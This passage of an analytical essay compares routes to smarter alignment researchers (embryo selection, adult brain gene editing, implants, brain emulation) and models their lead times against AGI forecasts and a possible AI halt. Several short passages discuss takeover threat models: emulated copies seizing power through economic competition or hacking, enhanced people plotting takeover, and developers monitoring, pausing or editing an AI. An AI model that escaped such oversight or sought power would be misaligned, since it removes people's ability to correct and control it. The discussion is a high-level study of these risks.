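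Step 2 is the one nobody can yet do in humans. In 2019 Karavani's team judged it not close to use in human reproduction. The EA Forum entry cites a median Metaculus forecast that the first child from such eggs or sperm will be born by 2033. A single birth would not show that repeated selection is feasible, because that requires the cells to work several times in succession without the DNA degrading in culture. A cautious laboratory would want to see that in animals first.

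Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the former MIRI researcher, now works to speed up this research, which he calls reprogenetics. His *FAQ* (2026) describes lab-made eggs and sperm, combined with repeated selection or editing, as a clear path to very large gains. His target is an average IQ of about 175 for the children of parents who want it, roughly the level of one person in a million. He expects emulation to take longer and considers it very dangerous.

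### Twenty years of childhood

A child conceived at the end of 2026 will be old enough to begin research between about 2046 and 2051. With simple embryo selection, IVF takes a few months and childhood takes up nearly all the remaining time. Repeated selection might first require ten years of development and breeding, but childhood would still account for about 70 per cent of the total time.

More money could in principle speed up Davidad's emulation plan by buying more microscopes, but a government that spent $500 billion on reproductive biology would still have to wait for the children to grow up. One participant in the 2022 discussion suggested that people far more intelligent than anyone in history could make a difference at a much younger age. GeneSmith agreed, but thought that such extreme changes would probably do harm in other ways.

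GeneSmith's estimate was longer. GeneSmith reasoned that even the greatest geniuses have little effect on their field before about age 20, and their ideas then take time to spread, so age 30 might be more realistic. Adding ten years to develop and widely adopt the technology, GeneSmith calculated that AGI would have to arrive no earlier than 2062. Because of this wait, GeneSmith later looked into editing the genes of adults.

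Benson-Tilsen partly accepts the objection. If AGI comes within 15 years, he writes, reprogenetics is "almost totally useless", but he thinks nobody should be confident that it will come so soon and wants reprogenetics funded anyway. He puts the wait for the children at 15 to 20 years at least. In the *FAQ* and *New cause area*, he illustrates the value of speeding up reprogenetics by comparing a world that reaches safety in 40 years with one that takes 50. These figures are examples, not forecasts, and they include the years the enhanced people would need for their work, so they correspond to L + W.

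The lead time would be longer if doctors had to see how the first children turned out before creating many more. Benson-Tilsen thinks they would not need to wait, because billions of living people already show what the variants do, and laboratories can test the cell biology in animals. A critic replied that existing intelligence tests are imperfect and that selecting strongly on them might bring hidden harms, which would take decades to discover. Benson-Tilsen's argument is convincing for a child who scores 130, but few living people come close to his target of 175, so there is little evidence about such extreme combinations of genes. Some doctors would therefore want to watch a first group reach school age, which would add about ten years.

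### Lead times for each version

The estimates below count from the end of 2026 and allow 20 to 25 years for the children to grow up. The editing estimate uses GeneSmith's guess, made around 2025, that the technology was five to eight years away. The estimate for repeated selection uses the Metaculus date of 2033 and five rounds of breeding.

| Version | First children conceived | Old enough for research | Lead time | Likely gain in IQ |
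|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of selection | Now | 2046–2051 | 20–25 years | 2–7 points |
| Editing many variants | 2030–2033 | 2050–2058 | 24–32 years | Possibly 50–100 points |
| Repeated selection | About 2036 | 2056–2061 | 30–35 years | 25–57 points in five rounds, before diminishing returns |

The dates for the two stronger versions are optimistic because they depend on the missing step arriving on schedule and regulators allowing its use immediately. A ten-year delay in either would push the upper estimate of the lead time past 40 years.

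In 2021, a single round of selection would also have taken 20 to 25 years, and the genetic scores used to choose embryos were weaker then. GeneSmith allowed ten years for developing the stronger versions, which brought the total to 30 to 35 years, or 40 if the children had to reach 30. A crash programme might have cut development to five years, for a total of at least 25.

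## How long it would take to enhance adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the 20-year wait for children to grow up. The only time needed would be to invent a method, test it and treat people, so if any human-first route could succeed before an early AGI arrived, it would probably be a way of enhancing adults.

Benson-Tilsen (2024) compares methods for greatly increasing human intelligence in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He wants there to be many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above average. He thinks AGI raises philosophical problems that nobody alive could solve in the few decades available.

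Adults have a head start towards that goal, because a programme could choose whom to enhance. A 35-year-old alignment researcher already knows the field and can consent to the risks. A gain of 30 points would raise a researcher's IQ from 145 to 175, though the researcher might still need some training. In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's survey, one participant guessed that an adult who suddenly gained 30 points would need about ten years to master a new field. Researchers who stayed in their own field would presumably need less time.

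### Editing genes in a living brain

GeneSmith first thought of editing adults' brains in about 2022 but dropped the idea because it seemed impossible. In one gene therapy for cancer, doctors remove a patient's white blood cells, add a gene, grow the cells and return them to the body. This costs $500,000 to $1 million and adds only one gene, whereas raising intelligence would take hundreds of changes. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (GeneSmith and kman, 2023) later set out a detailed plan for editing adults' brains.

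The plan relies on two recent tools, base editors and prime editors. The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA, and cells often repair the cut badly. Base editors, which date from 2016, chemically change a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. Prime editors, which came about three years later, cut one strand and write a short new sequence from a template. Together, the two tools can make about 90 per cent of the changes that GeneSmith and kman want.

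The editors would have to reach most of the brain's roughly 200 billion cells. A treatment would go like this:

1. A laboratory packs the genetic instructions for making an editor into tiny bubbles of fat, called lipid nanoparticles. Some COVID vaccines use the same kind of package.
2. A doctor injects the particles into a vein, since a needle in the brain would mostly treat the cells near it.
3. A molecule on the particles' surface gets them through the blood-brain barrier, the layer of cells that keeps most large molecules out of the brain.
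4. Neurons absorb the particles, build the editor and change their own DNA. The editor then breaks down.
5. The doctor repeats the treatment with instructions for a new set of changes.

The third step is difficult. Most particles end up in the liver. The surface molecule that GeneSmith and kman suggest had so far carried a cancer drug to the brain's non-neuronal cells, so neurons might need a different one. Viruses enter cells more easily, but after one dose the immune system learns to destroy them. A gene therapy lab manager who commented on *Significantly enhancing adult intelligence with gene editing* thought choosing and making the edits was relatively easy and delivering the editors inside a living body was the hard part.

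It is also unclear how many edits one cell can take. The average variant adds about 0.2 IQ points, so gaining 15 points would take about 75 edits if every edit worked perfectly. In 2023, the most edits GeneSmith could find at different places in one human cell's DNA were 31 with base editors and three with prime editors. Both results came from a laboratory cell line that is unusually easy to edit. A student had made several thousand edits in one cell, but only by targeting a gene with thousands of copies. GeneSmith suggested making about 100 edits per round. At that rate, the 2,500 edits in the more ambitious version of the plan would take 25 rounds, and the immune system would have to tolerate every round.

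Different neurons would also receive different sets of edits. GeneSmith is somewhat reassured that a typical neuron has about 1,500 random mutations by age 45 and still works. But most random mutations fall in places where they have little effect, while the edits would target places that matter.

### Whether an adult brain would respond

Genetic studies compare people whose DNA has differed since conception, so they cannot show the effect of changing a variant in an adult. Some genes are active almost entirely before birth. The activity of one gene involved in the growth and movement of young neurons peaks in the second trimester of pregnancy and falls about eightyfold by the age of 27. Other variants may raise intelligence by enlarging the brain, which stops growing in adulthood.

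On the other hand, about 84 per cent of genes are active somewhere in the adult brain, and groups of genes involved in synapses and in the insulation of nerve fibres stay active throughout life. GeneSmith and kman guessed that the average variant would have half as much effect in an adult as in an embryo. They also assumed that half the edits would succeed in an average cell, that the tools could make 90 per cent of the desired changes, that 98 per cent of the variants were in regions safe to edit, and that mistakes would cost 5 per cent of the benefit. Multiplying these gives

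0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21.

An adult would therefore get about a fifth of the gain that perfect edits would give an embryo. GeneSmith and kman estimated that the genetic data of 2023 would allow an embryo to gain at most about 30 points, so an adult would gain about 6. GeneSmith later gave a more optimistic figure for embryos of 70 points or more, which would mean about 15 for an adult.

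Better data would make editing much more effective. The intelligence scores available in 2023 were based on data from about 135,000 people. GeneSmith and kman calculated that with data from three million people, 250 edits might raise an adult's IQ by more than 15 points, and 2,500 edits by more than 100.

These large figures depend heavily on GeneSmith and kman's guess that 50 per cent of the effect of editing would remain in adults. A reviewer on LessWrong did not believe that editing could substantially enhance an adult, because so much of adult ability depends on how the brain develops, and thought that perhaps 1 to 20 per cent of the effect would remain. That would reduce a gain of 100 points to between 2 and 40. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling is 30 to 45 points, for similar reasons. The reviewer's doubts seem justified, since GeneSmith and kman had no experiment to support their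 guess.

One proposed test is to edit adult cows and see whether their milk yield changes, since breeders already have good polygenic scores for milk production. This would show whether the method works at all, but an udder is a poor stand-in for a fully developed brain.

### How soon adult editing could be ready

GeneSmith and kman planned to start with cells in a dish and move on to mice, cows and possibly chimpanzees. They would then treat people with a serious brain disease, and only after that try to enhance healthy volunteers. They estimated the first year would cost about $800,000. GeneSmith gave the project a 10 per cent chance of having something ready for human testing within five years, or by the end of 2028.

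Others expected a longer wait. One LessWrong commenter thought that large gains in adults would take at least 15 to 20 years, even with good funding. In *We have to upgrade*, a discussion from March 2023, another commenter argued that even a method that worked in chimpanzees would need about 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and human trials. Counting from 2026, a wait of 15 to 20 years would end between 2041 and 2046, only about five years before ordinary embryo selection begun now would produce results.

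Progress since 2023 has been modest. Around 2025 GeneSmith was running a company that develops ways to make many edits at once, which is necessary for editing both adults and embryos. GeneSmith described the work as slow but said the company had found several new ways to make editing more efficient. Investors seem more interested in embryos. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) describes a Californian company, Bootstrap Bio, that was raising money to edit them.

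Research on inherited brain diseases may solve the delivery problem anyway. *In Vivo Brain Reprogramming with Precise Spatial and Temporal Controls*, from the US health research agency ARPA-H, describes a company's work on nanoparticles that carry gene editors to the brain. But *What Intellia's breakthrough means for Rett*, from RSRT, a charity that funds Rett syndrome research, says standard nanoparticles cannot cross the blood-brain barrier and laboratories are still developing alternatives. These diseases usually involve one faulty gene, so the companies treating them have little reason to learn how to make hundreds of edits.

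In 2020–2022, feasibility was the main obstacle to adult editing. Prime editors were new, nobody had published a plan like GeneSmith's, and GeneSmith had given up on the idea without considering how long it would take. A plan now exists, and researchers could test its early steps within a few years. Feasibility is still the bigger obstacle, but if those tests succeeded, the length of human trials would become the main one.

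### Brain implants

Brain implants have improved quickly. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, gave Casey Harrell, who is almost completely paralysed by ALS, an implant that turns his attempts to speak into words. He has used it independently for two years with 99 per cent accuracy and works full time, according to Constantin (2026) in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*. In September 2026 the company Paradromics announced that its first participant, a woman with motor neurone disease, had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone. Another company's patient has controlled a computer by thought after a stroke. The leading companies are now moving from small feasibility studies to the larger trials that regulators require, as Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*.

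These devices restore abilities that most people already have. An implant that decodes attempted speech cannot transmit information faster than its wearer tries to talk. If someone speaks 150 words a minute and each word carries about ten bits, the rate is 25 bits a second. A healthy alignment researcher already reaches that rate by speaking, so would gain nothing from the implant.

A faster connection to a computer might help a little, for instance by giving instant access to facts and calculations, but a researcher can already get both from a laptop in seconds. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, argued that people are limited more by how fast they think than by how fast they communicate. He also doubted that implants could greatly enhance a developed brain, since many differences in ability between people arise early in brain development. Benson-Tilsen added that programmers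 do not know how to write software to do useful processing for a network of neurons.

He sees more promise in connecting parts of the brain to one another with wires. White matter, the long insulated fibres between brain regions, makes up about half of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. The body uses a lot of energy on these fibres, which suggests that long-range communication matters for intelligence. Extra connections might therefore make a person smarter, and the neurons would learn to use them.

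Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a large effect would probably take more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, which would be unacceptable at that scale. A hundredfold increase would take about 13 years if the number of connections doubled every two years, and about 33 if it doubled every five. Engineers would then have to find out whether the extra connections helped. Linking two people's brains might take only a hundredth as many connections, so someone could try it fairly soon, but Benson-Tilsen is not sure it would make the pair better at philosophical problems.

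A participant in the March 2023 discussion had studied neuroscience to develop implants and genetic enhancement, at first expecting substantial enhancement in 15 to 30 years and AGI in 80 to 100. After a few years of doctoral work, the estimate for enhancement had risen to 50 to 75 years, partly because universities made it hard to do research meant to improve healthy people. The AGI estimate had fallen over the same period, so the student now expected AGI to come before enhancement, and left for machine learning and later AI safety.

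For implants, too, feasibility was the main obstacle in 2020–2022, because nobody knew what to connect to the brain to make a healthy person more intelligent. The recent trials have not changed this, though they show that surgeons can put in an implant that works for years, as any enhancing device would have to.

### Drugs, stimulation and training

People can already use drugs, magnetic stimulation of the brain and mental exercises, but the effects are small. Benson-Tilsen dismisses most of these methods as "weaksauce", though he cites no trials. He guesses that magnetic stimulation might remove something that holds a person back but would not raise the limit of their insight, because people already reach that limit some of the time.

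His general reason for expecting small effects is an argument from evolution that he calls Algernon's law. If a simple chemical change made people more intelligent without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. There are exceptions, such as changes that use more energy. People who were often short of food may not have been able to sustain them, but a modern researcher can eat more. The argument therefore makes a powerful and harmless drug unlikely without ruling it out.

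Trials usually report effects in standard deviations, and a drug with an effect of 0.2 would add 3 points to an IQ score. Gaining 30 points would take ten such drugs whose effects added up perfectly. A higher score may also reflect alertness or practice. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* calls it a key challenge to find good reason to believe that a method raises general intelligence at all.

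More ambitious treatments would change how the adult brain grows. *Overview of (Some) Biotech-Based Adult Intelligence Amplification Approaches* (2025) cites research in which differences in dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals, accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in IQ among the people studied. A drug might encourage neurons to grow more dendrites. But the research shows only a correlation, and uncontrolled growth could cause seizures or tumours. The survey gives no reliable estimate of the IQ gain from any method it covers.

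Existing drugs and training were too weak to matter much in 2020–2022, and they still are. The time they take was never the obstacle. The treatments that would change brain growth are at a much earlier stage, and nobody has shown that they would work.

### Choosing between adults and embryos

The lead times in the table start from 2026. They are rough, and Benson-Tilsen says he made up the numbers in his own summary table.

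| Method | Possible gain in IQ | Lead time | Greatest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing adult brains | 2–45 points | 15–20 years or more | Whether the variants still act in adults |
| Brain implants | Unknown | 13–33 years for enough connections, if they double every two to five years | Whether more connections would help |
| Existing drugs, stimulation and training | Probably a few points at most | None | Whether they raise general intelligence at all |

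Benson-Tilsen still prefers enhancing embryos, but GeneSmith turned to adults because AGI might arrive before enhanced children grew up. Short AGI timelines are therefore a reason to try adult methods rather than embryo selection, even if those methods will probably fail. If MIRI's leaders had objected only to the wait, adult enhancement would have been the obvious thing to investigate in 2020, but nobody then could have shown them a method that was likely to work.

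## Whether enhanced people would solve alignment

Enhancement could be feasible without being useful. Even if one of these methods worked and nobody built AGI before the enhanced people were ready, those people might fail to solve alignment or might even add to the danger.

### Smarter people might build AGI sooner

Several people have asked Benson-Tilsen whether human intelligence amplification (HIA) would just produce more clever people to build unaligned AGI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that HIA would reduce the risk overall. He collects reasons to think otherwise in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, and although he doesn't believe all of them, some make him hesitate.

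He assumes that anyone could use the technology, because he thinks restricting it to good people would be impractical and probably wrong. AI companies could then recruit enhanced people with money and status, as they already recruit talented people despite years of warnings about extinction. Extra talent might also help AI research more than alignment. Someone with a new training method can try it, see whether it works and combine it with other people's methods. In alignment, the most important problems appear only in an actual AGI, so researchers learn less from experiments and have to understand most of the known obstacles before they can add anything. Enhancement might not speed up regulation much, because regulation depends on patiently persuading adults, most of whom are not enhanced.

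His main answer is that alignment takes more intelligence than AGI does, so a general rise in intelligence should favour alignment. Suppose, using invented thresholds, that useful AGI research requires an IQ of 145 and useful alignment research an IQ of 160. Among a million ordinary people, about 1,350 could do the AGI research and 32 could do the alignment research. If everyone gained 15 points, those numbers would rise to about 22,750 and 1,350, a 17-fold increase for AGI and a 43-fold increase for alignment. The alignment group grows more because a bell curve thins out faster the further it gets from the average. But the example counts people who could work on alignment, and all 1,350 of them might take jobs at AI companies instead.

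In an online discussion, another participant doubted that the intelligence a problem requires is a good measure of how hard the problem is for a society to solve. The work of Newton and Maxwell probably took more intelligence than helping to invent a decent steam engine, but the engine took more people and labour. Benson-Tilsen guessed that alignment is hard in both ways.

He also hopes that millions of geniuses would make AGI less tempting by curing diseases and creating wealth without it, and that smarter leaders of AI companies would see the danger. A critic replied that these leaders are already considerably smarter than the critic, yet reason worse about the risk. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this wasn't a very strong argument for enhancement. Another reader thought people were trying to build AGI because they believed they could, not because the world was short of geniuses.

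MIRI's staff have largely accepted the worry about racing. Muehlhauser raised a version of it in 2013, and Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It website that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They want to shut down the AI companies first, which would remove most of the problem, but governments would have to enforce the halt against cleverer people than any they have yet had to police. Benson-Tilsen points out that governments can detect large data centres much more easily than theoretical research on ordinary computers. Enhancement might therefore reduce both T, the time until AGI, and D, the delay that a halt could provide.

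### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also offers what he jokingly calls a three-line proof that enhancement would reduce the risk. It uses Bostrom's reversal test, which asks people who oppose a change whether they would welcome the opposite change:

1. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AGI.
2. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest one.
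3. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

He admits that this isn't really a proof, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* contains a reply to it. Society developed whatever ability it has to control dangerous technology while people had today's level of intelligence. A sudden change in intelligence might disrupt those controls, in which case the present level could be safest just because institutions have adapted to it.

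The first step is also doubtful. If everyone in the example above lost 15 points, the number able to do AGI research would fall from 1,350 per million to 32, and AGI would presumably arrive much later. Almost nobody could work on alignment, but there would be less need for it.

Dai's guess that the risk first rises and then falls with the builders' intelligence fits this better. If humanity is still on the rising side, a small enhancement would increase the risk and only a large one would reduce it. The reversal test can't distinguish small enhancements from large ones, so it gives little support to widespread embryo selection that adds five points.

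### Whether enhanced people would keep human values

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that aligning greatly enhanced people would be harder than aligning an AI. He imagined spending as much on enhancement as is spent on data centres today. At roughly $100,000 a child, a trillion dollars a year would produce ten million exceptionally intelligent people annually, and society would soon depend on their decisions.

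Millidge was not reassured that enhanced people would be human, because people are often selfish, some scheme, and power tends to make them worse. Developers have far more control over an AI than over a person. They can choose its training data, monitor its reasoning, pause it, edit it or go back to an earlier version. If they align one AI, they can copy it, whereas every enhanced child would be different. An experiment in producing better people would also take about 20 years. Millidge asked what anyone would do if a tenth of a generation were brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over.

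He rejected the idea that being human gives people special access to good values. In his view, people get most of their morality from their culture, largely through language, and language models can learn it the same way.

The best reply is that enhanced people would need much less control. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned" on If Anyone Builds It, because people share basic motives and can usually follow one another's reasoning. People can also tell, to some extent, who is kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. Parents can't edit a child's mind, but most children grow up caring about others, and every society has long experience of raising children. Enhanced people would also mature at a normal speed and could not copy themselves. Millidge granted that this slow pace would give everyone decades to prepare.

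Developers' control over an AI is also useful only if they can tell which version is safe. They can restore an earlier version, but that doesn't help if it has the same hidden fault.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enhanced people would only need to become clever enough to design a safe superintelligence, not keep their own minds stable while growing into one. This works well for a few hundred people slightly more capable than von Neumann. It is much weaker for ten million people a year with IQs of 300, since nobody has any experience of such people.

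It also works better for adults than for embryos, because nobody can tell by looking at an embryo whether it will become kind. In a reply to *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, GeneSmith proposed making children who were more altruistic than average as well as more intelligent. Millidge doubted that genetic studies could predict personality reliably at such extremes, because the studies include so few people with such extreme traits. A programme could instead wait until the children grew up and choose among them, but the ones it rejected would still be extremely intelligent.

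Millidge expects the technology to work eventually but questions its usefulness. MIRI's leaders accept only a weaker version of his argument, the worry that enhanced people might seize power.

### The power of an emulated person

An emulation could become much more powerful than an enhanced child because its owners could copy it, speed it up and edit it. Salamon warned in her talk for MIRI that a group of copies of one person might take over through economic competition or by hacking other computers, and that edited brains could "become inhuman fast".

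Salamon still thought emulation was probably the safer path. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon 2011) reports that the vast majority of participants in a 2009 workshop agreed in an informal poll. Her first reason was that psychologists already know a lot about humans, so people could choose good candidates and design suitable institutions in advance. Her second was that fast emulations could watch over later, less human AIs. Her third was that they could do more thinking for each unit of computing power available to them, which would favour understanding an AI over building it by brute force.

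One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update asked whether humanity should put more effort into uploading human minds. Another answered that even the nicest person might accidentally destroy everyone after becoming superintelligent and running for millions of subjective years. For example, a physics experiment might go wrong, or the emulation might decide that everyone would be better off in a hive mind. The second reader argued that people are fairly safe today only because no individual is vastly more powerful than the rest.

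The first reader suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them slowly, so that none got far ahead. The critic agreed that emulations would be safer than a superintelligence made by machine learning, but expected them to provide only a few extra years. A third participant objected that such capable minds should also be much better at avoiding mistakes. This participant added that if even they would probably fail, alignment looks hopeless and a temporary pause only postpones the disaster. The critic answered that the pause should be indefinite.

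If an emulation had a one-in-a-million chance of making a fatal mistake in each subjective year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one for a million years. But a million subjective years would take a thousand calendar years at Salamon's thousandfold speed, and 200,000 at the fivefold speed that current chips might allow. At fivefold speed, a 20-year alignment project would give each emulation only a century of thought. The critic's scenario therefore requires an emulation that has already made itself enormously faster, which a cautious programme would try to prevent.

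Such limits depend on computer security, because a thief could run a stolen emulation without them. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that open development would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favoured openness.

This objection applies to the usefulness of emulation without limits on speed, copying and editing. It is much weaker against a small team of emulated researchers running at nearly human speed, though such a team would get less done.

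### Emulation research might produce AGI first

MIRI's circle was also concerned about what would happen before anyone completed an emulation. After the 2011 Singularity Summit, a two-day workshop discussed whether to speed up emulation research. The participants' best guess was that humanity should not. AGI timelines were the deciding consideration, because they thought pushing the technology would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner. They weren't confident in the alternative either, and put the chance of a good outcome at about 14 per cent if AI built from scratch came first.

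MIRI published the workshop's report, one of its few published verdicts against working on a human-first route. The participants worried that emulation research would shorten the time until AGI; their objection was not that emulation would take too long. The report also considered brain-inspired AI likely to arrive before emulation. This puzzled one reader, and another explained that some parts of the brain are simpler than others, so engineers will probably be able to simulate those parts long before they can emulate a whole brain.

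*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a complete human emulation would be very helpful, but that researchers would first produce partial ones, such as an accurate model of how a neuron changes over long periods. AI developers could use these immediately. The essay estimates that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would do harm, and considers it implausible that a large project could keep its results secret until it finished.

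Researchers might try to save time by using machine learning to fill in whatever they couldn't measure, but according to the essay, this would make the emulation less safe. Training a model to be capable is easier than training it to work as a particular human does, so the emulation might seem human for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg were less worried. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that they concluded emulation research may not help AI developers much, because copying a brain doesn't necessarily require understanding its algorithms. That is plausible for mapping the brain's wiring, and *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that this mapping might be beneficial. But an emulated researcher would need to be able to learn, so building one would require discovering how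 synapses change with experience, which is also what an AI developer would most want to know about the brain.

This objection is that attempting emulation could hasten AGI, not that emulation is infeasible or that a finished one would be useless. It is strongest when AGI would otherwise be far away, because then the brain research might be what brings it about. AI has improved enormously since 2011 without copying the brain's learning rules in detail, so those rules may now make less difference to when AGI arrives. The genetic routes mostly avoid the problem, since geneticists can find variants linked to intelligence without learning how the brain works.

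### How much enhancement is enough

Opinions differ on how smart researchers must be to solve alignment. Muehlhauser thought today's smartest people could probably do it if there were no race to build AGI, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want many people somewhat smarter than von Neumann. Benson-Tilsen's target is an IQ of 205. He considers himself very smart, but has said that he is "too dumb to even really get started" on alignment, and that smarter people he has worked with have also failed. One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggested that raising the average IQ by only 20 or 30 points might help a great deal, because humans are barely intelligent enough to have technology.

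These are guesses, and nobody can test them in advance. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a very imperfect but sufficient measure of problem-solving ability. But an IQ of 205 is mostly a statistical extrapolation rather than something a test can measure. If IQs followed the bell curve exactly, a world of eight billion people would contain about 0.01 people at that level.

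The guesses still show which methods could be strong enough. If embryo selection raised everyone on Earth by five IQ points, the expected number of people above 205 would rise to only about 0.1. If a stronger method produced children with an average IQ of 175 and the usual spread, about 2.3 per cent would exceed 205, so getting 200 such people would take about 8,800 children. If only one in twenty of them chose to work on alignment, the programme would need about 176,000 children. If an IQ of 175 were enough, half the children would qualify and the programme would need 8,000.

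A small secret project could therefore supply the researchers only if 175 is enough or most of the children agree to do the work. At the larger scale, the worries about racing and values also grow, because more than 160,000 of the children would be doing something else.

### If alignment stays out of reach

Enhanced people might still fail to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that alignment doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable to them, but they grant that some scientific problems can be too hard for even the best human scientists. Their example of Einstein doesn't show that anyone could solve alignment with as little evidence as he had. A critic suggested to Benson-Tilsen that people might remain unable to solve alignment after every reasonable enhancement, and would then keep trying to stop everyone from building AGI until something unexpected wiped them out. Benson-Tilsen called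 this plausible.

Intelligence may also not be what researchers lack. Benson-Tilsen compares the danger to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. A reader of his essay, assuming an IQ of 145 for the sake of argument, cited an estimate that 11 million people were above it and pointed out that almost none of them were working on AI risk. The reader concluded that strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Other assumptions reduced the estimate to between one and eight million, which hardly affects the argument.

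But almost nobody at any level of intelligence works on this risk, so the rate among the most intelligent people has to be compared with the rate among everyone else. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world worked on it, and that 100 of them were among the five million most intelligent. Then one in 50,000 of the most intelligent group would work on it, compared with about one in nine million of everyone else. Intelligence would be strongly related to taking the risk seriously, even though nearly all very intelligent people ignored it.

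Benson-Tilsen considers this the most important open question about enhancement. He tentatively answers that good judgement requires both intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. People who have those traits would benefit from being more intelligent, but people who lack them could make up for it only with great effort. He therefore thinks that enhancement would be valuable but that the children's upbringing would matter too. In *New cause area* (2026), he still thinks enhancement would reduce the risk but isn't sure.

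Enhanced people could also be useful without solving alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such people might design better treaties, laws and professional rules, which are difficult intellectual problems too. The main contribution of enhanced people might then be to make a halt last longer, and humanity would depend on that halt while alignment remained unsolved.

If alignment is too hard for any mind that enhancement could produce, the plan fails however late AGI arrives. MIRI's staff do not seem to have thought alignment was that hard, not even Muehlhauser, who was the most sceptical of them about the value of higher intelligence.

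## Which would come first: a calculation from the stated dates

Lead times and AGI forecasts are both uncertain, so comparing them gives a probability. MIRI published no such comparison. The model here is new and simple enough to check on a pocket calculator.

Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it arrives. If the median wait is m years, the chance that the world still has no AGI halves every m years. After L years it has fallen to

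2^(−L/m).

This is the chance that a route with lead time L has its people ready before AGI.

Soares's 2021 forecast of an 85 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 means that 2^(−49/m) = 0.15, so m, the median time to AGI, is about 18 years. A route that takes 25 years then has about a 38 per cent chance of coming first, and a route that takes 40 years has about a 21 per cent chance.

One round of embryo selection would take about 25 years, as would a stronger genetic method under a crash programme. Forty years allows for delays in the stronger methods or in emulation. It also leaves time for 15 years of research after a 25-year route.

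| Forecast | Median wait (m) | 25-year route comes first | 40-year route comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 31 years | 57% | 41% |
| Soares, 2021 | 18 years | 38% | 21% |
| Poll of MIRI's researchers, 2023 | 9 years | 15% | 5% |
| Close to the shortest forecasts of 2026 | 2 years | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Each row starts from the year of the forecast, except Cotra's, which starts from 2021. With a median of two years, a 25-year route has about one chance in 5,800 of coming first, and a 40-year route about one in a million. But the later forecasts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* imply medians of up to about 20 years, which would give a 25-year route a chance of about 42 per cent.

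### Other shapes of forecast

The yearly chance of AGI is unlikely to stay constant, but other curves give much the same answers. Under a lognormal curve, for example, the yearly chance starts very low, rises for some years and then slowly falls. A lognormal with the same median as before, which also reaches 85 per cent by 2070, gives the 25-year route a 37 per cent chance of coming first and the 40-year route a 20 per cent chance.

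The model fits Cotra's forecast less closely, because assuming a constant yearly chance gives twice her figure for 2031. But interpolating between her own three dates gives the two routes about 59 and 42 per cent, close to the table's figures.

The shape of the curve matters more for very slow plans. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group whose track record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year, put the median at 2041, again about 18 years away. The group's probability of AGI by 2050 was 63 per cent, close to the model's 65. By 2100, the group's figure was only 81 per cent, compared with 95 in the model, and it did not reach 90 per cent until 2164. Someone with Soares's median could therefore give a plan that takes most of a century a 19 per cent chance of finishing first, nearly four times the model's 5 per cent. For the 40-year route, Samotsvety's figures imply a chance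 of roughly 31 per cent instead of 21.

### The effect of longer timelines

A route has an even chance of coming before AGI when the median wait for AGI equals the time the route needs. A 25-year route has a 15 per cent chance of coming first if the median is 9 years, 38 per cent if it is 18, and 62 per cent if it is 36. For a 90 per cent chance, the median would have to be about 164 years.

Rob Bensinger used a similar figure to explain his pessimism in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He called timelines a major reason for it, and said he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away. If the median is 200 years, the two routes have a 92 and an 87 per cent chance of coming before AGI. Bensinger was much less hopeful about 50 years, because he thought even the minimum alignment work could easily take longer, and he thought AGI could well be 5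 or 15 years away. He was not writing about enhancement in particular.

### A twenty-year halt

If governments halted AI development for 20 years, and the yearly chance of AGI afterwards was the same as before, AGI could arrive first only in the remaining L − 20 years. With Soares's median of 18 years, the halt raises the chance that the 25-year route comes first from 38 to 82 per cent, and the chance that the 40-year route does from 21 to 46 per cent. With the poll's median of 9 years, those chances rise from 15 to 68 per cent and from 5 to 21 per cent.

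The halt multiplies a route's chance of coming first by about 2 when the median time to AGI is 18 years, by almost 5 when it is 9, and by about 1,000 when it is 2. With the halt, the 25-year route would have an 18 per cent chance even if the median were two years. Human-first routes therefore depend on a halt far more when AGI is expected soon.

In this model, the halt's start date does not matter as long as the halt starts before AGI arrives and ends before the route is ready. It does matter if AI becomes easier to build during the halt. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power not yet used for AI, among the things that could increase the danger. Suppose that the median is 9 years and that chips made during an immediate 20-year halt double the yearly chance of AGI arriving afterwards. The 40-year route's chance of being ready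 before AGI then falls back to 5 per cent, the same as with no halt, and the 25-year route's chance is 46 per cent instead of 68. A halt that also limits the supply of chips would avoid much of this reduction.

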